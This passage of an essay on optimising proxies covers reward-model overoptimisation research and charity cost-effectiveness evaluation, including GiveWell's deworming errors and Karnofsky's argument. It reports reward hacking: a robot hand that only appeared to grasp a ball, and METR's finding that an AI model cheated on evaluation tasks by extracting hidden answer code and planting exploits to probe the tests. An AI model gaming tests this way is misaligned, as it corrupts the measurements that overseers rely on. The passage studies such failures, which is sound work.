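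They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n*, this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain *R* in the gold score followed these two curves:

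best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how much the first steps help and β how quickly the benefit wears off. On the first curve, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. On the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain from best-of-*n* would peak at about 1,400 answers and would not disappear until about 200 billion.

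Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence, though the extra answers increased *d* by only 30%. Nobody has observed the far end of either curve, where the loss grows without limit. Gao and colleagues also note that the formula for reinforcement learning fails near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

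Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better under optimisation. More training data also raised the gold score and weakened its decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised seemed to matter little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

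Gao and colleagues blame the decline mostly on extremal failure, since bell-curve noise alone would never make the gold score fall. A proxy trained only on ordinary answers may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true at lengths outside its training data. This would also explain why the gold score can fall even though Kwa and colleagues found that errors in one such model seemed to be light-tailed. A sample of ordinary texts doesn't show what the errors are like in the texts that optimisation produces. Extremal failure remains an interpretation, because Gao and colleagues inferred it from the shape of the curve and did not test it separately.

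Their calculation for repeated training supports the same conclusion. Suppose the developers divide the training into *k* equal stages. Before each new stage, they collect fresh comparisons of the model's current answers and train a new proxy on them. The final gain then rises by β*d* log *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances from each stage can be added together. In this calculation, the new comparisons help because they come from the conditions that optimisation has reached.

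The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold standard was itself a model. The curves describe the gap between a small model and a large one of the same general design, and the two may well share some errors. The experiment did not include the gap between the judgements people give and what they really want. That gap appeared in earlier work at OpenAI, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

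### How often, and why

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the point where optimising a proxy further starts to lower true value. They used simulated decision problems, where they could calculate true value exactly. In these problems, an agent crosses a grid, walks along a cliff it may fall from, or moves through a random network of up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies, some very close to the true reward and some far from it. They then optimised the proxies harder, step by step.

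True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This figure is a poor guide to how common the pattern is in practice, because people don't choose their proxies at random, and a different mix of problems would have given a different share. But the experiments show that the pattern can occur in simple settings without noise, learned reward models or cheating, and that it often doesn't occur.

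One explanation for this failure is geometric. Each way of behaving can be described by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. All possible ways of behaving then form a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy each point in a fixed direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves straight towards higher proxy scores also gains true reward. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

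In an invented example, an agent has a budget of 3 to divide between *x* and *y*. True value is *x* + 3*y* and the proxy is 2*x* + *y*, so the directions that raise them fastest are 45 degrees apart. The agent starts with nothing spent and buys two units of *x* for each unit of *y*, because that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | *x* | *y* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
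| Budget runs out | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Until the budget runs out, the agent can increase both *x* and *y*. After that, it has to give up *y* to get more *x*. A proxy of *x* + 2*y* would have moved the agent in the opposite direction along the budget limit, to a true value of 9. Small differences between proxies can therefore matter little at first and later determine which corner the agent ends up in.

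The budget plays the same role here as the circle in Garrabrant's example. In both cases, the relation between the proxy and the true value changes because the agent has reached the limit of its options, even though neither formula changes. Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to derive a rule for stopping before the decline, provided that the agent can put a limit on how far apart the two directions might be.

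### What has held up since

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also described these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Penalising length, the most obvious irrelevant feature, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, so the gold standard was again a model.

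The finding on size is less certain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and that under the direct methods a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. The two results may be compatible, because under the direct methods the language model also serves as the proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies withstand optimisation better.

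*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most thorough successor so far. It examines how much more pressure an agent can safely apply when its proxy has learned from more data, a question Gao and colleagues had left without a clear answer. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and came from a different family than the proxies, which had between 0.6 and 4 billion, so shared errors are somewhat less of a worry.

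They derived a limit before running the experiments. If the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

Pressure beyond log *M* does not raise this limit, and it risks overoptimisation. So the right amount of pressure grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. To double the largest possible gain, the developers would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

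The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99% of the variation in that score, while a straight line in the number of comparisons explained 57%. The plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows slowly with more comparisons. The pattern remained when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. The researchers have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training the language model.

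The comparisons all came from the original model's answers. Adding more of them helped, but each further gain required far more data than the one before.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods such as best-of-*n*. The proof must exclude proxies whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, because true value keeps rising as those proxies are optimised.

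The initial rise in true reward isn't guaranteed either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning raised its average proxy reward from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while its true reward stayed near zero. The proxy favoured longer answers, and the answers ended up clustered near the maximum length allowed. As in Garrabrant's circle, the limit of what was possible determined where the optimiser stopped, but here the true reward didn't rise first.

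### A measurement outside its range

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The measurement assumes that a model that passes a task has done the work, and that the test suite contains enough tasks of about the right length. Both assumptions were in doubt when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

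GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its early submissions to find out what the tests would check. Its time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

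| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each interval expresses only the uncertainty within one treatment, and the first, from 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. An analyst who had only that interval could not tell how much the estimate depended on the choice of treatment. This uncertainty is structural because the three treatments define a pass differently, and none of them is obviously right. A model that finds a bug has shown some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

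METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The largest is well beyond the range in which the suite gives reliable results, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that require judgement than on coding. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of them useful.

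## Charity evaluation: letting one number choose the grant

Donors rarely see the results of their donations. Unlike someone who buys a bad kettle, a donor who pays for a bad health programme on another continent may never find out, and the people it fails have no say in next year's donation. So donors look for a number to choose by. For decades a popular one was the overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration and fundraising instead of its programmes.

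### The overhead ratio

American charities report on their tax returns how much they spend on programmes and how much on overhead, such as offices and fundraising, so anyone can look up the ratio. Judging charities by this ratio assumes that only the money spent on programmes does good. The ratio does expose charities that spend nearly everything on raising more money, but it doesn't measure what the programmes achieve. Suppose one charity has 5% overhead and a programme that does one unit of good per thousand dollars, and another has 30% overhead and a programme ten times as good. A thousand-dollar donation does 0.95 units of good at the first and 7 at the second.

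A charity that wanted a lower overhead ratio could move costs around in its accounts. Researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University studied American tax returns for the year 2000 and found that 37% of charities with at least $50,000 in private donations reported no fundraising costs at all. A charity could also cut the spending itself, and the same researchers found broken computers and staff who lacked the training their jobs required. In 2009 Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, of the consultancy Bridgespan, called the result the nonprofit starvation cycle. Funders expect low overhead, so charities spend too little on it and report even less, which confirms the funders' expectations. Four youth charities that Bridgespan studied reported overhead of 13% to 22%, when the real figures were 17% to 35%.

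The relabelling is a causal failure, since it changes the ratio without changing the charity. The broken computers are a case of an omitted feature, because the ratio gave no credit for working equipment and charities underinvested in it. The evidence for underinvestment comes mostly from case studies and surveys, which show that charities went without things they needed, but not how much less good they did as a result.

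### A better proxy

A cost-effectiveness estimate includes the results that the overhead ratio leaves out, and it also shows how much waste matters. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) quotes an example from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages effective donations. A charity called Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on treating children for intestinal worms. The example relied on an unsound estimate that this treatment bought a year of healthy life for $3.40. Given that figure, the price would rise only to $4.60, still far better than most alternatives, even if the charity wasted the other 26%.

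*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell bases its estimates on the burden of a problem, the cost of a programme and the programme's effect on the problem. GiveWell multiplies the burden by the effect, divides by the cost, and expresses the result as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor households in cash. Its example is a campaign to distribute insecticide-treated bed nets in Uganda. The quartiles in the table are GiveWell researchers' own judgements.

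| Input | Best guess | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 | $30 |
| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Malaria death rate among under-fives | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| **Value compared with cash** | **18 times** | **7 times** | **27 times** |

Two years of protection, a death rate of 0.6% and a reduction of 51% come to about six deaths prevented for every thousand young children reached. GiveWell then adds 15% for deaths prevented among older people and 71% for the higher incomes that protected children earn later. It also makes several deductions, the largest of which is a third, for the chance that another funder would have paid for the nets. GiveWell judges that there is an even chance that the true value is below 7 or above 27.

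Multiplying uncertain inputs makes large errors more common. Suppose each of three inputs is independently equally likely to be double or half its true value. One time in eight, all three are double and the estimate is eight times too high. The estimate is also biased upwards, because each input averages 1.25 times its true value and the product therefore averages about 1.95 times the truth.

A cost-effectiveness ratio can also mislead when the cost is uncertain. A commenter on GiveWell's blog imagines a text-message reminder for vaccinations that does $2 worth of good and costs either $0.10 or $1. Averaging the two costs first gives $3.6 of good per dollar. Calculating the ratio at each cost and then averaging gives $11. If the two costs are equally likely, $11 is the right figure for a donor with a fixed sum to spend, but nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reminder costs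 $0.10. The commenter concludes that the donor should find out the actual cost before relying on either figure.

### How deworming came second

The $3.40 figure came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 reference work that compares health programmes. The World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies produced it with $3.5 million from the Gates Foundation. DCP2 measures health in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. A year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on how severe the illness is. For example, a year of blindness counts as 0.6 DALYs.

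According to DCP2, treating children for soil-transmitted worms prevented a DALY for $3.41. This made it the second most cost-effective programme in the book, after hygiene promotion. A dollar spent on it did as much good as $34 spent on family planning or over $90 on drug-resistant tuberculosis. An article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure.

In 2011 GiveWell tried to find out where the DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming came from. After months of correspondence with six scholars, it obtained the original spreadsheet and found five errors, which it described in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. The scholars who made the estimate confirmed the main errors.

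The spreadsheet estimated how many children in a group of schoolchildren had each symptom, then multiplied that number by the symptom's severity and the drug's effectiveness. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from treating one symptom, a mental impairment caused by roundworm, and three errors inflated that figure.

| Error | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| Counting every child at risk of the impairment as having it, when only 5% do | 20 times |
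| Using the number of cases per million children for a group of only 208,530 | About 5 times |
| Giving the impairment a severity of 0.463, after somebody swapped two entries in a table, instead of 0.024 | About 19 times |

Together, the first three errors overstated the benefit of curing this symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The whole estimate was wrong by a factor of about 100, because the errors had less effect on deworming's other benefits. The other two errors concerned whipworm. The spreadsheet had swapped the severities of two symptoms and recorded one of them as lasting 0.05 years instead of a full year. Correcting these made deworming look better, lowering the cost from $515 per DALY with only the first three errors fixed to $326.43 with all five fixed.

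A follow-up post, *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, lists the figures GiveWell reached along the way.

| Version of the estimate | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Severity of the roundworm impairment corrected | $23.92 |
| All corrections | $326 |
| All corrections, and lasting effects included | $138 |
| Independent estimate by a GiveWell volunteer | $82.54 |

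The corrected figures also differ by region. With lasting effects included, preventing a DALY costs $77 in East Asia and the Pacific, $83 in Latin America and the Caribbean, $203 in South Asia, $260 in sub-Saharan Africa and $412 in the Middle East and North Africa. A funder that spent the same amount in each region would pay an average of $138 per DALY, but that average doesn't show that the cost varies more than fivefold between regions.

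GiveWell thought the corrected calculation overstated the cost of deworming, which it estimated at $30 to $80 per DALY. During the investigation, GiveWell itself missed one of the five errors and at first miscalculated the lasting effects.

### Why the errors were near the top

Deworming's second-place ranking and the large error in its estimate are connected. A GiveWell researcher commented on the post that the more extreme an estimate is, the more extreme its error is likely to be. An error that made deworming look a hundred times worse than it is would have put it near the bottom of the list, where hardly anyone would have cited it.

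Suppose a table lists 100 programmes, and the logarithms of their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of ten. Five of the estimates are a hundred times too high, and the rest are exactly right. One of these five programmes will top the table about 80% of the time. A reader who checked ten programmes at random would probably find at most one error, and might reasonably conclude that the table was reliable.

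Nobody caught the deworming errors for five years, although a rough check would have been enough. The spreadsheet implied that Latin American children lost 11.2 million DALYs a year to roundworm impairment, while the official figure for all the effects of roundworm on the same children was 31,000. GiveWell suggests that few people can tell whether a cost per DALY is plausible, that worm specialists may not have the time or skills to examine a spreadsheet in detail, and that an aid organisation can use a wrong figure indefinitely without anything visibly going wrong.

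GiveWell concluded that it should rely less on such estimates and more on finding good evidence. The DCP2 estimate was too simple, since it took each drug's effectiveness from a single paper, and it was very sensitive to small mistakes. But adding detail would make it even harder for outsiders to check. Crouch replied that the errors were a reason to spend more on cost-effectiveness research, because such large improvements had been so easy to make. Carl Shulman, another commenter, noted that $3.5 million is tiny compared with the billions that governments spend on aid, and suggested paying independent teams to challenge the highest-ranked estimates first. That seems like a good way to find spreadsheet errors, but it would help less with the problem that a general estimate may not apply to a particular place.

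Deworming has that problem too. Another commenter noted that Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer's trial in Kenyan schools, the best-known study of deworming, took place in districts where 97% to 98% of children attended school, compared with an average of 63% in sub-Saharan Africa. A charity with long experience in the area delivered the drugs. In Niger, where about 40% of children attend school, a later study found school-based deworming much less cost-effective. An estimate based on the Kenyan trial could be accurate for Kenya and still mislead a funder that expands the programme into places like Niger.

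### Karnofsky's argument

A month before GiveWell published the deworming errors, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that nobody should take such estimates literally, even if they are unbiased. He was criticising a way of reasoning he calls explicit expected value. A donor who reasons this way admits that an estimate is extremely rough, but argues that it is as likely to be too low as too high. The donor therefore treats it as the expected value and gives to the charity with the highest one.

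He began with cases where this seems to go wrong. In one, a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he guesses wildly that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. On the explicit approach, he should let the child drown and donate the suit's value to the research. The approach also rewards secrecy, because a charity that publishes the details of its work may reveal that it falls short of the theoretical estimate.

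Another of Karnofsky's examples compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating website handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. This is shrinkage, with the ten imaginary reviews as the prior. Karnofsky notes that the website gave no justification for choosing ten, and that saying what an average charity achieves is harder still.

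So far this resembles the remedy for the optimizer's curse, but Karnofsky also claims that a higher estimate can be a reason to expect less value. Suppose the values of charities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation gives one charity a value of *X*. Karnofsky assumes that the error also has a standard deviation of *X*, because with a calculation this rough, the chance that the true value is about zero is the same however large *X* is. Shrinking the estimate towards the average then gives an expected value of *X*/(1 + *X*²), which peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1 and falls towards zero as *X* grows.

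In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky extends this to *K* independent estimates that all equal *X*. The expected value is then *X*/(1 + *X*²/*K*), which peaks at √*K*/2 when *X* = √*K*.

| Estimate (*X*) | Expected value, one estimate | Expected value, 4 estimates | Expected value, 16 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
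| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A donor with one rough estimate can never expect more than 0.5, however high the estimate, but can expect more after finding independent evidence that supports it. Karnofsky uses this to justify GiveWell's practice at the time, which was to require a reasonably high estimate and then prefer the charities with the strongest evidence. Independent evidence is hard to find because two spreadsheets about the same programme usually share data and assumptions.

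The argument also gives Karnofsky an answer to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Someone who thinks the threat has a one in ten thousand chance of being real seems obliged to pay if the number of people is large enough. In Karnofsky's model, the threat counts for less as that number grows.

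### Objections to the model

The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. He thought Karnofsky had confused maximising expected value with calculating it badly. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, replied that the objection was practical. Maximising expected value may be the right goal, he said, but people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs may do worse at it than people who use rules of thumb.

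Ord also doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested half of *X* or the square root of *X* instead. An error of half of *X* gives the same values as the column for four independent estimates, so the expected value still peaks and falls. With an error of the square root of *X*, the expected value is *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. Karnofsky's surprising result therefore depends on errors growing faster than the square root of the estimate. He defends his stronger assumption, that errors grow in proportion to the estimate, for back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the deworming spreadsheet gives it some support.

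Shulman objected to the assumption that the true values of charities follow a bell curve. If they did, no evidence could convince anyone that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because a hoax would always be more likely. Yet smallpox vaccination and the crop research of the Green Revolution probably were that good. Karnofsky answered that he had chosen the bell curve for simplicity, and that the same analysis works on the logarithm of the number of lives saved. Ord thought even a bell curve for the logarithm made extreme successes too rare.

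Using a logarithmic scale matters more than Karnofsky's reply suggests. If every estimate is likely to be wrong by the same factor, say five, then every estimate shrinks by the same proportion on that scale, and a higher estimate is always better news. A higher estimate can be worse news only if higher estimates are also wrong by larger factors.

Karnofsky relied on intuition for much of the adjustment because he thought it drew on more information than he could write down. But the optimizer's curse can also affect donors who compare charities informally. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares a group with other funding opportunities by how good each feels, and points out that this still involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation.

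### Ranking by the pessimistic case

GiveWell later relied much more on cost-effectiveness estimates, and in 2022 it offered prizes for criticism of them. Noah Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022) won one of the two first prizes. GiveWell funded programmes whose best-guess estimate passed a threshold, however uncertain it was. Haber argued that this rule favours programmes with noisy estimates, like the speculative ones in the toy model.

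Haber proposed that GiveWell vary the important inputs at random over plausible ranges, in a Monte Carlo simulation, and choose by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. Suppose one programme has a best guess of 12 times cash with a standard deviation of 10, and another has a best guess of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, their 20th percentiles are 3.6 and 8.3, so GiveWell would choose the second.

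The rule penalises noise, but also risk unrelated to it. A campaign to change a law might have a 15% chance of doing 100 times as much good as cash and otherwise achieve nothing. Its expected value is 15 times cash, and its 20th percentile is zero. A funder that used the rule would never support the campaign, even if it knew these odds exactly.

One commenter objected that the problem is smaller if a few programmes are far better than the rest. In one of Haber's demonstrations, the true values of programmes follow a bell curve. A programme at the 95th percentile is worth 3.5 and one at the 99th is worth 4.5, so a modest error can reverse their order. If instead the natural logarithms of the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the median programme is worth 1, the two are worth 12 and 33, and reversing them takes a much larger error. But a cost-effectiveness estimate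 multiplies several uncertain numbers, so better programmes will tend to have larger errors, which weakens the objection.

### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell answered in December 2023 that it already guards against the curse by adjusting the inputs. A follow-up of the children in the Kenyan deworming trial found that deworming raised their adult incomes by 10%. Nobody had replicated this result, and the effect on outcomes such as years of schooling was too small to explain it, so GiveWell cuts it by 87%, to 1.3%. It keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths. For drugs that prevent malaria during the rainy season, where several good trials agree, it accepts the measured effect almost unchanged.

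GiveWell already lowers its estimate for deworming because the evidence is weak, so ranking programmes by the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness would penalise deworming twice for the same weakness. It could instead remove its adjustments and move the final estimate towards what it would expect from a programme of that kind. It prefers to adjust the inputs because its researchers have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly affect incomes than of how cost-effective a deworming programme could plausibly be.

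GiveWell also found places where it had not been sceptical enough. Its model reduced the benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for mosquitoes that resist the insecticide. This difference, which may have drawn money away from Chad, came from very noisy tests whose results ranged from 0% to 100% in many countries. The model also implied that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi in Nigeria, although rotavirus vaccine had reduced severe stomach infections by 54% in an Indian trial.

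GiveWell acknowledges that it cannot check the adjustments, which weakens the reply. It believes that the 87% cut brings its model closer to the truth, but nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. If the right cut were 74%, the income benefit would be twice as large. Haber's method has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose the ranges, and GiveWell doesn't expect ever to learn which approach is better. Neither approach deals with structural uncertainty, which is one reason GiveWell also consults experts and looks at a charity's record.

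The disagreement could affect which charities get money. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* sketches an explicit adjustment that changes GiveWell's ranking of New Incentives, a charity that pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. Deworming also came to look less valuable, for reasons unrelated to noise. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should assume deworming's income benefit fades over time instead of staying constant. GiveWell expected this change to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding.

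### GiveWell in 2025 and 2026

GiveWell has not adopted Haber's rule. It had promised to publish quartiles for its final estimates. When asked about them in a forum post, *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their…*, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen said it had not added them yet and should. He also confirmed that the quartiles would not determine its decisions.

GiveWell has put more effort into looking for mistakes. In late 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, trying to find ways the case for it could be wrong. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that in 2024 this work led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants it would otherwise not have made, and to withhold about $20 million it would otherwise have granted, out of a total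 of about $340 million. The most important change was to use several sources for the burden of disease, one of the three inputs that the model multiplies. GiveWell lacks the staff to examine every grant this way, so in 2025 it tried using AI as a critical reviewer (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2026). It also increasingly pays for surveys and studies to settle the inputs it is unsure of (*Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, 2026).

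Other funders' estimates provide a partial check. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, compared its own models with GiveWell's and found that the same grants were on average 18% more cost-effective under its own. Such a small difference is reassuring because the two funders use different methods, with GiveWell more sceptical about evidence but counting more kinds of benefit. But an average can hide large disagreements about single grants, and two funders that read the same trials will share some errors.

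In the year to January 2026, GiveWell approved 131 grants worth $418 million. It generally considered only programmes it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the average was about 16 times. It aims to grant at least $500 million in 2026. It plans to spend at least $2.5 billion in new funding on malaria alone between 2027 and 2032, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*.

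### A ranking is not an allocation

The charity that does the most good per dollar may not be the best place for another $100 million. It may run out of villages that need nets or nurses to hire, or it may expand into places where fewer people have the disease it targets. Charity evaluators use the term "room for more funding" for how much more money a charity can use well.

Suppose a funder has $50 million and knows exactly how much good three charities can do with it, compared with giving the same money as cash. Charity A does 30 times as much good as cash with its first $10 million, 12 times as much with its next $10 million, and 4 times as much with anything beyond that. Charity B does 15 times as much with its first $20 million and 6 times as much after that. Charity C does 10 times as much with its first $30 million.

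| How the funder spends $50 million | To A | To B | To C | Good done (equivalent in cash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the top-ranked charity | $50m | 0 | 0 | $540m |
| Equal shares | $16.7m | $16.7m | $16.7m | $797m |
| Each dollar where it does most good | $20m | $20m | $10m | $820m |

A donor with $1,000 should give it all to A if A's first $10 million of funding is still unfilled. A large funder that follows the same ranking loses a third of the good it could have done, and does worse than one that ignores the ranking and splits the money equally. The estimates are all correct, but they describe the charities before the money arrives, and a large funder changes those conditions.

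The remedy is to rank charities by how much good the next dollar would do at each, and to update the ranking as money comes in. GiveWell does roughly this by funding opportunities above 8 times its benchmark wherever it finds them, and $309 million of its latest $418 million went to programmes outside its four top charities. The threshold is probably a better guide to what a further donation would achieve than the average of 16 times the benchmark, because the best opportunities may already be funded.

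Room for more funding also depends on what other funders do. After the United States cut its foreign aid, GiveWell spent about $53 million on 25 grants that directly addressed needs created by the cuts. Programmes that had been a poor use of extra money because a government was already paying for them could now be among the best uses.

### How much better are the best charities?

The best reason for donors to select hard despite these problems is that charities seem to differ enormously in cost-effectiveness. The DCP2 estimates roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About 69% of them lie within a factor of 10 of the average on that scale, and over 97% within a factor of 100. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later collected similar data on health, education and social programmes and found roughly the same shape. The top 2.5% of programmes were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective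 as the median, and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean.

These are differences between estimates, and errors make them larger. After the deworming investigation, Nick Beckstead, who commented on GiveWell's post, put the chance that simple mistakes had made another highly rated DCP2 estimate wrong by a factor of 10 at 30%, and by a factor of 100 at 10%. He thought this was good enough for the estimates to remain an important tool. A GiveWell researcher replied that errors this large and this common could explain the entire spread, because they would produce a similar table even if every programme in the book were equally cost-effective.

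This shows only that error could explain the spread. Beckstead's figures were guesses, based mainly on one bad chapter. The table shows how much the result depends on them. It assumes that both true values and errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, as in DCP2.

| Typical error in an estimate | Share of the spread due to error | Likely true value of a programme estimated at 100 times the median |
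|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 9% | 66 times the median |
| Factor of 3 | 23% | 35 times |
| Factor of 5 | 49% | 11 times |
| Factor of 8 | 82% | 2 times |

GiveWell's quartiles for the nets in Uganda, 7 and 27, correspond to a typical error of slightly less than a factor of 3. The typical error for most programmes is probably larger, because the evidence for nets is unusually good and the quartiles cover only the uncertainty included in the model.

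A noisy ranking can still be very useful. Among 100 programmes, the highest estimate will be roughly 320 times the median. If errors are typically a factor of five, the programme with that estimate is likely to be worth about 19 times the median. The estimate is about 17 times too high, but a donor who follows it still does far better than one who picks a typical programme. If errors are typically a factor of eight, the top-ranked programme is likely to be worth only about 3 times the median.

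Rare, huge errors like those in the deworming spreadsheet change this surprisingly little. In the example where five of 100 estimates are a hundred times too high, one of those five usually ranks first. Because it has to beat the other four, it tends to be a good programme, typically worth about 20 times the median. The donor misses the best programme in the table, which is worth about 300 times the median. Deworming did about as well as this example suggests. GiveWell's own estimate of $30 to $80 per DALY was roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost, but GiveWell still called deworming highly promising.

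## Ethical decisions: acting on one moral measure alone

A funder that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness knows that its number is a proxy for something else. Someone who acts on a moral theory may believe that the theory's measure is true value itself. Utilitarians, for example, believe that the right action produces the greatest total welfare. They consider welfare the whole of true value, so they have no reason to look for anything it leaves out.

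Welfare can still be a proxy, because utilitarianism may be wrong, or right about only part of morality. Even if it is entirely right, nobody can observe the total welfare an action will produce, so a utilitarian maximises an estimate. A moral theory also covers more decisions than a grant budget does, such as whether to keep a promise, visit a sick friend or tell a customer the truth, and usually nobody else checks the estimate.

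### Errors, neglect and scale

The optimizer's curse can make a dishonest plan look best to someone who is neither selfish nor biased. Suppose the director of a small charity is choosing a fundraising appeal. She knows from experience that an honest appeal would do 10 units of good. She can also think of ten misleading appeals, each of which would really do 5, because some donors would find out and stop giving. She can't tell how many would, so her estimates for these appeals are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, at least one misleading appeal looks better than the honest one 82% of the time. If she always chooses the appeal with the highest estimate, she does 5.9 units of good on average, rather than the 10 she would do by always choosing the honest one.

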